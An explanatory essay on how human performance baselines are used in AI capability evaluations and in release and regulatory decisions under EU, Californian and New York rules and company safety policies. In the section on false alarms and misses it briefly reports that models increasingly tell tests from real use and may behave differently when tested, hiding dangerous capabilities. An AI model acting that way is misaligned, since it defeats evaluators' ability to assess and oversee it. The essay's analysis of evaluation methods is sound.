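# Using human performance as the yardstick in AI capability evaluations for release and regulatory decisions

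## What it means to compare an AI system with people

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, and some governments now run their own tests. Much of this testing is meant to establish whether a system has become so capable at something, such as finding security flaws in software or advising on laboratory work, that its developer should add safeguards or hold it back. This kind of ability has no natural unit, so evaluators tend to describe it by comparison with people. They might say that the system outscored most specialists, finished a job that takes a professional an hour, or enabled beginners to do something they otherwise could not. A *human comparison point* is any measure of what people can do that helps to interpret an AI system's result.

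Comparisons between AI systems and people now inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and regulators may later use them to restrict a model, withdraw it or fine its maker. A comparison can be interesting as research but too weak to support such decisions. Whether it is strong enough depends on who the people were, what they had to do, how precise the result is, and which mistakes the public can tolerate.

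### Why 48% means little by itself

A model's test score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of human experts on the same test. Human experts score 48% on Chemistry QA, a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. Experts score 38% on the companion biology set, so a model with 48% on both would match them in chemistry and be clearly ahead in biology. Experts score lower still on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives an average of 22.1% for expert virologists, who had internet access and answered questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model answered fewer than half the questions correctly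 in 2025 but outscored 94% of these virologists.

Nearly the same number can also mean something else entirely. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI built from real office work, found that graders judged 47.6% of the best model's pieces of work to be as good as a professional's or better. That is a share of contests, not of correct answers, and a figure near half means rough parity. (Only rough, because ties count in the model's favour: two equally good professionals would each score somewhat above 50%.)

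*Best Practice*, the guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that human results let an evaluator judge whether 10% is a strong performance or a poor one. Nine national governments and the EU wrote the guide together. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, says developers should supply either human results or another reference point, with reasons for trusting it.

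The human baseline deserves as much suspicion as the model's score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says in its text that PhD holders score roughly 40–50% on its two question sets, but the caption beneath its chart gives 38% for biology. Its experts also include people with equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. The choice of baseline affects the Institute's headline result, that the best models of 2025 exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60%. If the baseline is 38%, the top model score is about 61%. That score is only about 35% higher than a baseline of 45%, the middle of the range in the text.

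### Kinds of human comparison point

The chemistry and virology figures compare how AI systems and people *scored on the same test*. A *human baseline* is a measurement of how a defined group of people performs on the same tasks that the AI system receives.

*The time a skilled person needs* to complete a task can serve as a label of its difficulty. A "one-hour task" takes a skilled person an hour, though a model may complete it in four minutes. The UK AI Security Institute labels a set of cybersecurity tasks this way. It timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It acknowledges that human time is an inexact predictor of whether a model will succeed, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. The label is still useful for tracking trends. The length of the cyber tasks that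 models could complete unaided grew from under ten minutes of expert time in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

When a task has no answer key, evaluators rely on *an expert's rating of the output*. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals supply tasks from their own jobs along with the finished work. Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the human and model versions without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. In a study like this, "expert-level" means that experts who compared the finished work did not consistently prefer the human's.

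*The work of a job* is a looser standard. Employers know roughly what they mean by "the work of a junior researcher", and a company's safety policy may use a similar phrase. It is hard to test, because a job includes working out what needs doing and talking to the people who know. *GDPval* wrote out the full context for its office tasks and excluded work that depends on proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or communication between people. A high win rate on it is therefore good evidence of how well a model produces documents and spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence that it can do an employee's job. The same caution applies to the UK AI Security Institute's levels for cyber tasks, which range from apprentice (under a year's experience) to expert (typically over ten years), because a model that completes an expert-level task has done only one of the things that usually take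 an expert.

All of these comparisons set a machine beside a person, but a trial with a *control group* compares people with people. One group attempts an unfamiliar task with the model's help, while the control group attempts it with only ordinary references such as books. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes ordinary tests, which measure a model's output on a fixed set of questions, from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without the model and measure how access to it changes what they achieve. Such a trial is clearly the closer measure when the worry is misuse by beginners, but it is slower and more expensive, which is one reason test scores are so often used instead.

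Finally, there are *human error rates in real use*, such as the number of crashes human drivers have per million miles. These rates come from records of everyday activity rather than tests, so they reflect real conditions. But the people and the AI system may have driven on different roads and in different weather, and evaluators have to correct for that.

### From a threat to a decision

A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests a model before its developer releases it or puts it to wide internal use. It starts from a threat, such as a model helping someone with no training to cause biological harm, or from an intended use that could go wrong. The developer or regulator turns this concern into a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which it must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. The human comparison usually enters here, well before anyone runs a test, because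 a phrase like "meaningful help to a novice" already refers to people. The comparison is often vague. *Principles and Guidelines* criticizes many thresholds for not specifying whether the person in the comparison already has AI help.

Evaluators then need a test that is relevant to the threshold. It must be neither far too hard nor *saturated*, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best systems. People must also be able to attempt the tasks under similar conditions, so that their results can later be compared with the systems' results.

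The comparison also depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training used to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, without changing the model itself, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. An evaluator who skips this step may compare well-prepared people with a badly prepared model. The opposite error is to tune the prompts on the same questions used to score the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on most of the questions and reporting the score only on the 20–30% held back.

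In an assessment from April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had a week with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the usual filter on biological content switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. It outperformed every human specialist who had taken the test, although many of SecureBio's specialists answer only a subset of a test's questions.

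The comparison could inform the decision but not settle it, because the threshold was about novices and the comparison was about beating virologists at answering questions. Somebody still had to argue from one to the other. SecureBio judged that the model's reluctance to give practical detail probably limited its value to beginners, but that the model might still help experienced people to plan. It also said that nobody had yet checked how well the safeguards would stand up to a determined user. Evaluators can shorten this kind of argument by fixing a *decision rule* before they see any results. The rule states what action the developer will take if the score, or the difference between the groups, is above a set level.

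### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how similar a measurement's results are when someone repeats it with other people, graders, tasks or runs. *Validity* is how well the measurement supports the conclusions people draw from it, including those about conditions outside the test.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. If the written theory test for learner drivers were used to measure how well someone drives, a candidate who took it twice in a week would get about the same mark, and markers would never disagree about the score. But the mark would be nearly useless for telling who can join a motorway in the rain. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the relevant check, which is whether an evaluation covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure.

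SecureBio's 52.0% is very repeatable, with a margin of plus or minus 0.3 points over at least ten runs. That repeatability does not show what a person with the model could do in a laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" to match the support that PhD researchers give. *GDPval* is noisier, with graders disagreeing in more than a quarter of cases, but its tasks are things that people are paid to do. I would therefore trust it more for a claim about office work, though neither measure is strong evidence about laboratory skill.

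Evaluators distinguish construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions hold in the real world. Many tests come with little evidence of either. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 tests for language models, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or data to show that they measured it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that removing leaked questions and correcting wrong answer keys is worthwhile but does not by itself establish construct validity.

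Comparing a model with people demands more of a test, because the test has to measure the same thing in two very different test-takers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the general point that measurements can be used to compare two things only if they are valid. If a chemist and a model both score 48%, the chemist probably reasoned her way to her answers, but the model may have seen some of the questions in its training data, in which case the equal scores reflect different abilities.

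### Confidence intervals, false alarms and misses

Even a valid test yields an estimate, because evaluators test a sample of people on a sample of tasks, and other samples would have given slightly different results. A *confidence interval* is a range that expresses this uncertainty. Evaluators compute it from the data using a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

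The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found that the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI models as for a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, and the ends of the interval would mean about 41% and 66%. All three rates are higher than 20%, but they could lead to different decisions.

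A *false alarm* means declaring a threshold crossed when it is not, and a *miss* means declaring it not crossed when it is. Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model doubled the odds of success. The whole interval lies above two, so it would be fairly easy to conclude that the threshold had been crossed. If the promise had named a fivefold increase, the best estimate would fall just short of the threshold, and the interval would extend well above and below it. Either decision could then be wrong. A larger trial might narrow the interval, but until somebody runs one, the choice depends on which error would do more harm.

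Governments face this problem on a larger scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards when testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, the companies accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

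An evaluation can miss a capability for reasons unrelated to sample size. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better able to tell a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that behaves differently when tested can get a low score with a narrow confidence interval, and repeating the test will narrow the interval without correcting the score.

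## Which rules and release decisions rest on human comparisons

Developers choose most of the human comparisons that affect their models' release. European Union law requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but it does not require those evaluations to involve people. A voluntary code that most large developers have signed calls for human baselines only "where applicable". Under the companies' own safety policies, what happens to a model can depend on how it compares with a "novice" or an "expert".

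### The EU's AI Act compares models with other models

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they carry *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition therefore compares a model with the most advanced AI models, not with humans.

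The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to fall into this class. A model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users, but not human performance. The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

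A developer can contest that presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. Given how the Act defines high-impact capabilities, evidence that the model trails the leading models should help much more than evidence that it trails human experts. Imagine a model that scores 30% on a chemistry test where experts score 48%. If the best models score 35%, its developer has a weak case. If they score 70% a year later, the case is much better, although the model's standing relative to chemists has not changed. (The model scores are invented.)

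A definition that moves with the frontier keeps attention on the few companies whose models might do something new. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5–15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, because the definition refers to the most advanced models. They doubted that a fixed compute threshold would remain suitable for long.

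The weakness is that a model's danger to the public depends on what it enables people to do, and the release of a better model does not reduce that danger. A model that could guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure in 2025 can still do so in 2027, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. The compute presumption will still cover many such models unless their developers successfully contest it. But to know whether an older model was harmless, a regulator would need to compare people who have the model with people who do not, and the Act's definition does not call for that comparison.

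The Commission could add a comparison with human performance later. Article 51 requires it to update the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when changes in technology make this necessary. Under *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, such measures should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A human baseline could qualify if someone showed that it predicted risk better than a ranking of models does.

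Once a model is in the class, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires its developer to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also test the model adversarially, which means trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. Article 55 does not specify a human comparison point. If careful evaluators come to treat a human baseline as normal practice for some kind of test, a regulator could argue that "state of the art" requires one, and a developer who omitted it might have trouble defending the omission. The text does not settle whether that argument is correct.

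### Where the Code of Practice brings people in

Until a European technical standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Those who do not follow the code must show that they comply by other adequate means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

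That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mentions human baselines in its reporting rules. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all evaluation results that help in understanding the systemic risks and describe how the scores compare "to human baselines (where applicable)", across model versions and across test settings.

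"Where applicable" may mean that a developer must report a human baseline only if it has one, or that it should obtain one wherever a baseline would make sense. The first reading seems more natural because the phrase appears in a list of things to report, not in the instructions for testing. If that reading is right, the Code gives developers a slight incentive not to collect a baseline that might look bad.

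Trials with a control group play an even smaller role. The chapter lists "human uplift studies" as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, simulations and adversarial testing. Appendix 3, which specifies how signatories must run their evaluations, does not mention these studies. A signatory can therefore complete an assessment without observing anyone use the model.

Yet the chapter's description of the risks implies a comparison between people who have the model and people who don't. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of cyberattacks, and the Code describes both as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". To judge whether a model lowers a barrier, a developer must form some view of what people can do without it, even if that view rests on expert opinion. The Code does not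 specify who these people are, what other tools they have, or how large a change counts as significant.

It is more specific about quality. Appendix 3 requires every evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. A developer might show it with large enough samples, measures of statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real difference), or figures on how often human graders agree. To show external validity, the developer might document how the test differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them.

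These requirements should also apply to a human baseline, at least when a developer's argument depends on it. A finding that a model outscores a handful of specialists in virology is no more accurate than the estimate of the specialists' average. But the Code offers the samples and agreement figures only as examples of what "may" show validity, and it sets no minimum number of people. It lists indicative qualifications for the staff who *run* evaluations, such as a doctorate or three years of directly relevant work, but none for the people whose scores serve as the baseline.

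For the purposes of protecting a model against theft, the Code defines an outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the target. A security team therefore knows what skill, time, budget and tools it has to defend against. The Code describes the novice in a biological threat scenario less fully. A description as detailed as the attacker's would answer most of the questions that evaluators now have to settle for themselves.

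Signatories must also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. If the scenario involves a skilled criminal group, a tester who asks each question once and accepts the first answer has not met this standard. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had only a week with GPT-5.5, although the Code allows the necessary time to vary with the method.

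None of this by itself stops a release. The decision depends on *systemic risk tiers*, which each signatory defines for itself. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed. It must take measures to make the risk acceptable, which can include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

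A human comparison gains force under the Code when a company writes it into a tier. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, and "gives meaningful help to a novice" is hard to call measurable until the company specifies the novice, the task and the amount of help. The AI Office could reasonably ask a signatory for those details, though the Code does not prescribe them.

Comparison with another model leads more directly to exemptions. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and it knows of no other reason to expect more risk. The signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The new model is then exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk. The reference model must either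 have been on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the full assessment itself, which should prevent small gains from accumulating through a chain of exempted models. The Code also waives its security commitment for any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

These shortcuts are reasonable if the original assessment was sound. If the reference model's developer overestimated the skill of ordinary people, and so underestimated how much the model helped them, the newer model's assessment would repeat the mistake. Even a careful comparison of the two models would not reveal it.

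### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and seek recalls.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" about the developer's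 internal testing and safeguards. A developer that had justified release by comparing its model with novices could expect questions at that stage about who the novices were.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with certain obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. If the developer offers its own remedies during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

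These powers do not specify a human comparator either. The AI Office could commission a trial with a control group, rely on expert judgement, or act on a benchmark that involved no people. This flexibility is useful in an emergency, when a trial might take too long, but it leaves developers unsure which evidence would satisfy the regulator. Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for its evaluations, which could reduce this uncertainty. How strong the evidence must be for each kind of action and how courts review such decisions are separate questions.

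### California, New York and the middle powers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to naming a human comparator. Its duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when the result is mass casualties or very large losses. The statute does not define the expert, who could be a university lecturer or a specialist with years of practical work on the agent concerned. The virology scores in the previous section suggest that the difference between the two could be large.

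The phrase describes a danger but does not prescribe a test for it. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and they could meet that duty with a human baseline, a trial or neither. SB 53 also covers certain conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This is a legal comparison between the model's acts and human acts, and does not compare their skill.

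New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined critical harm mainly by casualties and the cost of damage, and did not require developers to measure against a set level of human performance. It too included a test of whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and leave developers much the same freedom to choose their own comparison.

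Elsewhere, developers usually have no duty to test their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions it mapped were in binding law. Almost every public evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings, so even an excellent human baseline from such a body could lead to no more than a published warning.

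### The comparisons that companies have chosen

Neither the EU nor California prescribes a comparator, so much depends on company policies. The table condenses the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025).

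| Area and threshold | People or pace named | What crossing it triggers | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | | | |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, seeking known kinds of weapon | Safeguards against misuse and theft | Their other tools; how much help is "significant" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | More capable actors, such as expert-backed teams, seeking novel weapons | Stronger safeguards | The team's size, skills and resources |
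| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background and the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert developing a novel threat; alternatively, no human involvement | Safeguards during development as well | The expert's speciality and experience |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A reviewed safety argument before release | Their skills and existing tools |
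| Amazon | A non-expert with publicly available research and tools | No release without adequate safeguards | Whether public tools include other AI models |
| **Cyber** | | | |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold | – | – |
| OpenAI, High | None; refers to automating attacks or removing bottlenecks | Safeguards before release | How much human work must disappear |
| OpenAI, Critical | None; refers mainly to work without human intervention | Safeguards during development as well | Whether skilled people could do the same work, and how fast |
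| Google DeepMind | People who attempt high-impact attacks | A reviewed safety argument before release | Their skills and existing tools |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge | No release without adequate safeguards | Practical experience; time allowed |
| **AI research** | | | |
| Anthropic | Earlier pace of AI progress, doubled | Stronger safeguards and further risk assessment | How to measure progress and identify its cause |
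| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers in 2024, each given a mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Security safeguards | Which tasks the assistant must handle |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Safeguards during development | How to measure a "generation" of progress |
| Google DeepMind | Any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at similar cost | Security measures; a reviewed safety argument | Which teams and projects to test |
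| Amazon | The human researchers whom the system would replace | No release without adequate safeguards | How much supervision may remain |

The biology thresholds specify the most kinds of people, and they differ mainly in what those people already have. OpenAI's threshold assumes a novice with the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. This addresses the complaint in *Principles and Guidelines* that thresholds often leave unclear whether the person already has AI help. But those conditions are hard to recreate for a control group in 2026. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, and although evaluators can block AI tools during a trial, they cannot remove what participants may have learned from chatbots over the preceding years.

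Amazon's comparison with publicly available tools is easier to reproduce, but the standard changes as those tools do. Once a rival's model gives good laboratory advice, a new model of the same quality may add little to what the public already has. Accepting this is reasonable in one respect, because a developer controls only its own release, and holding back a model will not protect anyone if an equivalent is already available. But if several developers reason this way, each release can add little beyond the others while the help available to a novice grows far beyond what it was when the policies were written. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would catch that growth, which a moving baseline would miss.

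OpenAI's cyber thresholds barely refer to people. They depend on what the system can accomplish alone, so an evaluator can judge whether a model meets them without deciding whether it is better than a professional. Human performance may still serve as evidence, since evaluators often judge whether a test target is realistically hard by how long an experienced specialist needs to break into it. That time depends on the specialist, so the choice of people affects the test rather than the threshold.

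In AI research, the comparison is with either a worker or a rate of progress. A worker is a familiar reference, but a mid-career engineer does much that a set of coding tasks leaves out, as *GDPval*'s exclusions showed for office work. A rate of progress avoids that problem because it looks at the outcome, but the evaluator must then decide what would have happened without the model, which is harder. If a laboratory advances faster because it hired more people or bought more chips, the evaluator might credit the model with too much. If a model helps greatly with writing code but the laboratory still has to wait for experiments to finish, a slow overall pace might conceal a large change in one part of the work.

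### How developers applied their thresholds in 2026

A single model can meet some of these thresholds but not others. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing at release, Anthropic treated the model in September 2026 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company also found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI research.

The two biological findings need different evidence. CB-1 concerns people with only a basic technical background, so a trial with beginners would be directly relevant. Such a trial would provide little evidence about CB-2, because an expert-backed team starts with much of the knowledge that beginners lack. A model that outscored individual experts on a written test would not necessarily make a team of them more capable either. To conclude that a model has *not* reached CB-2, an evaluator has to find tasks on which good teams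 still struggle and then check whether they improve when they use the model. Those teams are scarce, and finding no improvement in a small study would be fairly weak evidence.

The research finding depends on the word "sustained". A month in which several projects happened to finish would not show a lasting doubling in the pace of research. But if the company waits for a year of data, it may recognise the change only after working with the model for a year. The choice of period therefore affects whether a false alarm or a miss is more likely, however well anyone measures the pace.

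OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level in the same month. Under the 2025 wording, a model meets that threshold if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks from only a general goal. It does not have to beat any person's score, so one of the most consequential classifications of 2026 is largely independent of a human baseline. That seems the right choice for this danger, because if a system can do such work unaided at scale, the public has little reason to care whether the best human specialists are still slightly better.

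Developers may publish human comparisons without giving readers enough information to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares published model reports with the STREAM standard. Its first detailed example shows how more information about the human expert baselines in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro could have clarified the results. Even a threshold with a well-chosen human comparator is of limited use to outsiders if they cannot tell whose performance was measured.

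### Official guidance on measurement

Governments have begun to write technical guidance for evaluators, and it is strongest on automated tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST expects to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation. It asked commenters when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than the alternatives.

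The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST AI 800-2, which it cites as an initial public draft. The Network suggests using either human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose of an evaluation. For comparing AI with other ways of doing a task, it calls validated baselines, such as human performance, "beneficial" and says they should be statistically robust.

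The guide does not specify a number of participants, a maximum width for a confidence interval or a minimum level of agreement between graders, so an evaluator could cite it to support a baseline from ten experts or from two hundred. The Network does recommend a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size, but only for the number of test questions. Adding questions makes a model's score more precise, but it does not make a sample of ten experts more representative of their profession.

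The guide gives firmer advice on grading by software, where evaluators should check the software's marks against human marks on a representative sample. In a comparison with people, a grader that gives higher marks to the style of AI answers could make a model look better than an equally knowledgeable expert. The Network also treats preregistration (fixing the approach and objectives before collecting data) as best practice.

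Most of the company thresholds in biology fall outside the guide's scope. The Network leaves out uplift studies, expert assessments of whether a system can perform specialised tasks at a professional level, and the interpretation of results. It refers evaluators to RAND, an American research organisation, for suggestions on designing uplift studies. An evaluator who follows the guide can therefore obtain a sound score on a biology benchmark and still have no official method for deciding whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help.

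## Choosing the people, tools and score to compare against

A phrase like "expert level" doesn't specify which experts, what they may use, how long they have, whether they work alone, or which of their scores the model has to beat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes the same criticism of claims that a system matches "human" performance. Because such a claim doesn't specify which humans, whoever makes it can help it succeed by quietly choosing a favourable comparison group. A company interpreting its own threshold can do the same unless it settles these questions before testing.

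### Which score the model has to beat

Even when everyone agrees on the people and the test, the choice of summary score can change whether a model is judged better than the experts. In an invented example, ten experts score 22, 25, 28, 31, 34, 38, 41, 45, 52 and 74 out of 100, giving a mean of 39 and a median of 36. A model that scores 48 beats the mean, the median and eight of the ten experts, but not the best two.

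| Wording of the threshold | What the model must beat or match | Does a score of 48 cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Outperforms the average expert" | 39, the mean | Yes |
| "Outperforms the typical expert" | 36, the median | Yes |
| "Outperforms most experts" | At least six of the ten | Yes |
| "Matches the top tenth of experts" | 74, or 54–72 by common percentile formulas | No |
| "Outperforms the best expert" | 74 | No |
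| "Solves as much as the experts do between them" | At least 74 | No |
| "Expert level" | Unspecified | Yes or no, depending on the reader |

(The verdicts ignore sampling uncertainty, which is large with ten people.)

The mean uses every score, but one exceptional person can change it a lot. Without the expert who scored 74, the mean drops from 39 to about 35, while the median drops only from 36 to 34. The median is therefore the better measure of "typical" performance.

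Ten experts are too few to set a reliable threshold at the top tenth. The top tenth is one person, and the usual formulas for a 90th percentile place it at different points in the gap between 52 and 74. A model that scored 60 might pass or fail depending on the default setting of the evaluator's software. The best person's score is also an unreliable threshold. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a system to match the best person in a sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

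The last numerical row of the table is the *union*, the share of questions that at least one expert solved. The ten totals aren't enough to calculate it, because it depends on whether the weaker experts solved questions that the strongest one missed. It also grows with the number of people. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, gave each puzzle to about ten people from an online pool, and 98.8% of the puzzles had at least one solver. According to the study, a thousand people per puzzle would probably have raised the figure further. A union score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many people attempted each question.

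The cautious choice among these scores depends on the decision. If crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, a low bar such as the median triggers them sooner. But a low bar makes it too easy for a company to claim that its system is good enough to replace a specialist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to briefly justify a human summary score that is neither the mean nor the measure they report for the model.

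### How "human level" came to mean both 60% and 100%

ARC-AGI-2 is a later set of visual puzzles, meant to be fairly easy for people and hard for AI systems. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize (2025), published two human results at launch, 60% for the average member of its human panel and 100% for "at least 2 humans". The choice between these figures determines whether Google's Gemini Deep Think, which later scored 85%, counts as above or below human level.

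The 100% human figure for ARC-AGI-2 comes from the way the designers selected the puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and advanced only those that at least two people had solved, wholly or in part, within two attempts. The figure would therefore have been 100% however well the average person did. It is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but it is not anyone's score. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, no person is known to have scored 100% on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows the 100% beside a figure of 98% for people on the older ARC-AGI-1, but the 98% was one person's result on a full set of puzzles.

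The selection rule also admits some very hard puzzles. According to the forum post, a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve will sometimes have two solvers by luck. If nine people try it independently, the chance that at least two solve it is about 26%.

Other estimates of the average human score differ from the single figure of 60%. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of everything they attempted during testing, including puzzles left out of the final set. They also give 66% across all attempts and 75% when they aggregate by puzzle. The forum post estimates 53% or less for the puzzles used to rank AI systems, because nine or ten people tried each one and an average of about 4.8 solved it. These numbers could all be correct, since they cover different puzzles and average them in different ways. Anyone who sets a threshold at "average human performance" on this test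 would therefore still need to specify which average.

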